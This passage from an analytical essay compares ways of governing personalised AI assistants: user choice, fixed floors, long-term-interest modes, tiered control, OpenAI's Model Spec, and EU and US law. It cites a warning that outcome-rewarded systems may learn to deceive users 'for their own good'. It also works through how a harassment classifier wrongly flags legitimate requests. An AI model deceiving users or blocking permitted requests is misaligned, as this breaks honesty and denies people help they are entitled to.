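The floor is also less fixed than they suggest. They accept that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch, so they would let it write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. More generally, they would set the standard of integrity above the surrounding society's and tighten it as institutions allow. The hard limit on false assertions would stay the same, but developers would have to judge how strictly to treat spin and selective emphasis.

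### Considered and long-term interests

Another response to bad choices is to ask what the person would want on reflection. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that choices reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as lasting values. Someone who puts work before relationships may be ambitious or yielding to pressure, and the record of their choices looks the same either way.

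Tom's adapter gives caution a weight of −2.2, which could fit either a nurse who already knows the warnings or an anxious man who avoids them because they frighten him. Leaving warnings out may be fine for the nurse but dangerous for the anxious man.

Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices people make when addicted or poorly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what counts as addiction or enough information, and that preferences alone can't determine this. They propose "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind a preference and how it relates to a person's other values. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. Even with such a model, someone would have to judge whether Tom's stated reason was his real one.

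Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more practical proposal. Providers should offer at least one mode that they optimise for the user's long-term well-being instead of her approval of the next answer. Users would switch it on themselves and choose a role for the assistant:

- a concierge, which does what they ask
- a collaborator, which thinks with them
- a coach, which challenges them

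The assistant would have to justify any pushback, and the user could overrule it. Developers would judge the mode by later outcomes, such as regret or progress toward a goal.

The proposal takes a person's longer-term aims into account, but users can decline the mode and overrule it, so their present wishes still take priority. This makes it compatible with letting individuals decide. Its weakness is that the people who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to ask for it.

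A compulsory version would reach those people, but Kazeev and Phan warn that a system rewarded for good outcomes may learn to deceive users for their own good. For example, exaggerating the benefits of a treatment can make a patient more likely to keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a constraint that even a better outcome can't override.

Long-term outcomes are also hard to train on. They arrive weeks later, if the developer can observe them at all, and they have many causes besides the conversation. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that training tends to favour immediate and plentiful signals, so a developer could easily go back to measuring satisfaction. A user's later approval is only partly independent evidence, since the system may have shaped the preferences behind it.

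Long-term interest is the wrong test in Greg's case. It would give a coach a reason to challenge him, since he might regret the post, but humiliating the neighbour would be harmful even if it made Greg lastingly happier. Anderson and colleagues recognise this limitation and would add constraints on harm to others.

### Where the disagreement lies

The table applies each position to the four cases. The first column takes individual choice to its logical end, which Gârbacea does not do.

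| Case | Individual choice without limits | Collective procedure | Fixed floor | Long-term interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Ines chooses | Ines chooses, if the public leaves tone to users | Ines chooses | Ines chooses |
| Warnings | Omit them | Depends on the decision | Keep those needed to avoid misleading Tom | Challenge Tom, then let him decide |
| False claim | Confirm it | Depends on the decision | Correct it | Correct it |
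| Neighbour | Help Greg | Depends on the decision, but the neighbour has a say | Refuse if the post is false or unlawful | Refuse because of the harm to the neighbour |

The main disagreements are about how far an adult may endanger himself and which lawful harms to others an assistant should refuse to help with. There is little dispute about tone, and neither Gârbacea, Kazeev and Phan nor Anderson and colleagues would let the assistant simply confirm Nadia's belief.

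Whether to override Tom's wish depends largely on how the system learned it. If he has said that he wants no warnings and understands the risk, overriding him requires a strong reason. If an adapter has only inferred his wish from choices about recipes, he has never decided to go without warnings about medicine, so the system shouldn't withhold them on that basis.

### Three tiers of control

Kirk and colleagues propose a framework in which the state, companies and users each make different decisions. Users cannot override companies, and neither can override the state.

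| Tier | What it covers | Who sets the rule | Who puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Answers that are very likely illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence | The state, through national or supranational law | The company that provides the model |
| Two | Optional restrictions and requirements | The model provider or the company that builds an application on it | The same companies |
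| Three | The user's own preferences | The user | The system, within the limits of the other tiers |

Users could reasonably choose rude or sarcastic answers, so Ines's request belongs in the third tier. Greg's belongs in the first if the post threatens his neighbour with violence. Otherwise his case, like Tom's and Nadia's, will usually fall into the second, because laws rarely forbid an assistant to omit a warning, repeat a medical myth or write something unkind. Companies would therefore decide the hardest cases in practice.

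Companies also have considerable power in the first tier. Legislators write the law, but the model provider has to interpret it and turn it into refusals. Any limit the provider sets applies to every application built on its model. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the influence of app stores and web hosts, which can shape online platforms by refusing to carry them.

The framework has gaps, some of which Kirk and colleagues point out. They don't say what principles companies should use to fill the second tier. They assume that companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them. And anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model without the original provider's limits.

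Putting the state at the top also relies on its laws being reasonable. Kirk and colleagues' first tier contains only restrictions, but Kazeev and Phan note that some governments require AI systems to endorse particular claims. If such a claim were false, no answer could satisfy both the law and the floor, so the developer would have to obey the law or leave the market.

### OpenAI's rule for its own products

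In the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI commits that personalisation in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". The rule also covers customisation and localisation, except where the law requires localisation.

The levels determine who can change a principle and how. OpenAI explained in the February 2025 version that a guideline is a default that can be overridden without an explicit instruction, for example because of context or the user's history. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. At the next level up, users can change a default only with an explicit instruction. Developers and OpenAI control the levels above that, and users can't override them.

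A per-user adapter infers what someone wants from their history, so on a natural reading it should be allowed to change only guidelines. It could make Ines's answers more sarcastic if friendliness is just a guideline. But if a health warning rests on a higher-level principle, Tom's long record of rejecting warnings is not enough to remove it. OpenAI's commitments for its consumer products also include easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which supports keeping the warning.

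The protection depends on which principles OpenAI makes guidelines, because personalisation may change any of those. The company says it prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to empower users and avoid paternalism. OpenAI makes these decisions itself, and its stated goals combine the public's interests with its own. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists them as empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and maintaining the company's "license to operate".

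The rule can also change with little notice. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would stop publishing a blog post for every update and would post new versions on the document's website. The commitment covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, so it doesn't limit how another company personalises an application built on the same models.

### Limits in law

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets one limit that companies can't change. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when several conditions hold:

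- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

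The words "aim or effect" matter for personalisation because an adapter has no intentions and its developer may not have planned any harm. The Act's recitals confirm that a provider need not intend significant harm for the ban to apply. But the threshold is high. Confirming Nadia's belief because she asked for confirmation probably isn't a manipulative technique. Even the earlier system that taught a user to crave alarming news might escape the ban unless it caused significant harm. And a person who is merely lonely doesn't clearly belong to any of the groups the Act lists.

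Some places have more specific rules for companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A personalised assistant could fit that description, although the law exempts some products, such as customer-service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. By default, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. New York's narrower law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human and a protocol for responding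 to signs of suicidal thoughts.

These duties fall on the operator, so an adapter can't remove them by learning that a user dislikes crisis messages. However, neither state's law has a general ban on flattery, agreeing with a false belief or reinforcing a preference the system created. Most conflicts between personal and population judgements remain for companies and users to settle.

### Setting a limit and judging a case

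The people who set a limit need not be the ones who judge whether a particular case has crossed it. In the EU, for example, legislators wrote the ban on manipulation, but a company first judges whether its own product complies. National authorities and courts may review that judgement.

Deciding which requests break a rule can matter as much as setting the rule. Suppose everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't help with harassment, and a company enforces this with an automated classifier. Out of 10,000 requests to write about a particular person, 100 seek help with harassment. The classifier flags 90 of these, but also flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, which is 99 requests. More than half of the 189 flagged requests are therefore legitimate, and some may come from people trying to report harassment. An engineer can change who gets help by moving the classifier's threshold, even if the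 rule stays the same.

The judge also needs to be independent of the preference in question. If Tom's reward model is used to decide whether a warning is essential, his dislike of warnings will influence the decision, which is one reason to keep safety in a separate model. A provider that profits when users spend more time with its product has a conflict of interest too, so it is a poor sole judge of whether the product serves their long-term interests.

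Several of the proposals include some form of review. Gârbacea calls for independent audits and a right to an explanation, while Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let outsiders challenge it. The table combines these ideas into one possible division of responsibility, which nobody appears to have tested.

| Case | Who sets the limit | Who judges first | Who reviews the judgement |
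|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Ines | Ines | No review needed |
| Warnings | Tom for routine warnings, a public body for those that prevent serious harm | A safety model that Tom's adapter can't change | Medical experts |
| False claim | A published standard of accuracy | The assistant, using the best available evidence | Independent experts |
| Neighbour | Legislators, and the company for lawful cruelty | The company's classifier | A human reviewer, then a court if someone sues |

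Nadia's case is simple because the evidence about antibiotics and colds is clear. Where experts disagree, a rule against confirming false claims would let whoever judges the claims decide which are false. In those cases, the assistant should describe the disagreement instead of enforcing one side.

Review works best for people who know that a decision has affected them. Tom can see that his answers still contain warnings and can complain. If the classifier misses Greg's request, Greg's neighbour sees only the finished post. The neighbour may never learn that an assistant helped write it, and an appeal process that only users can start will leave him out.
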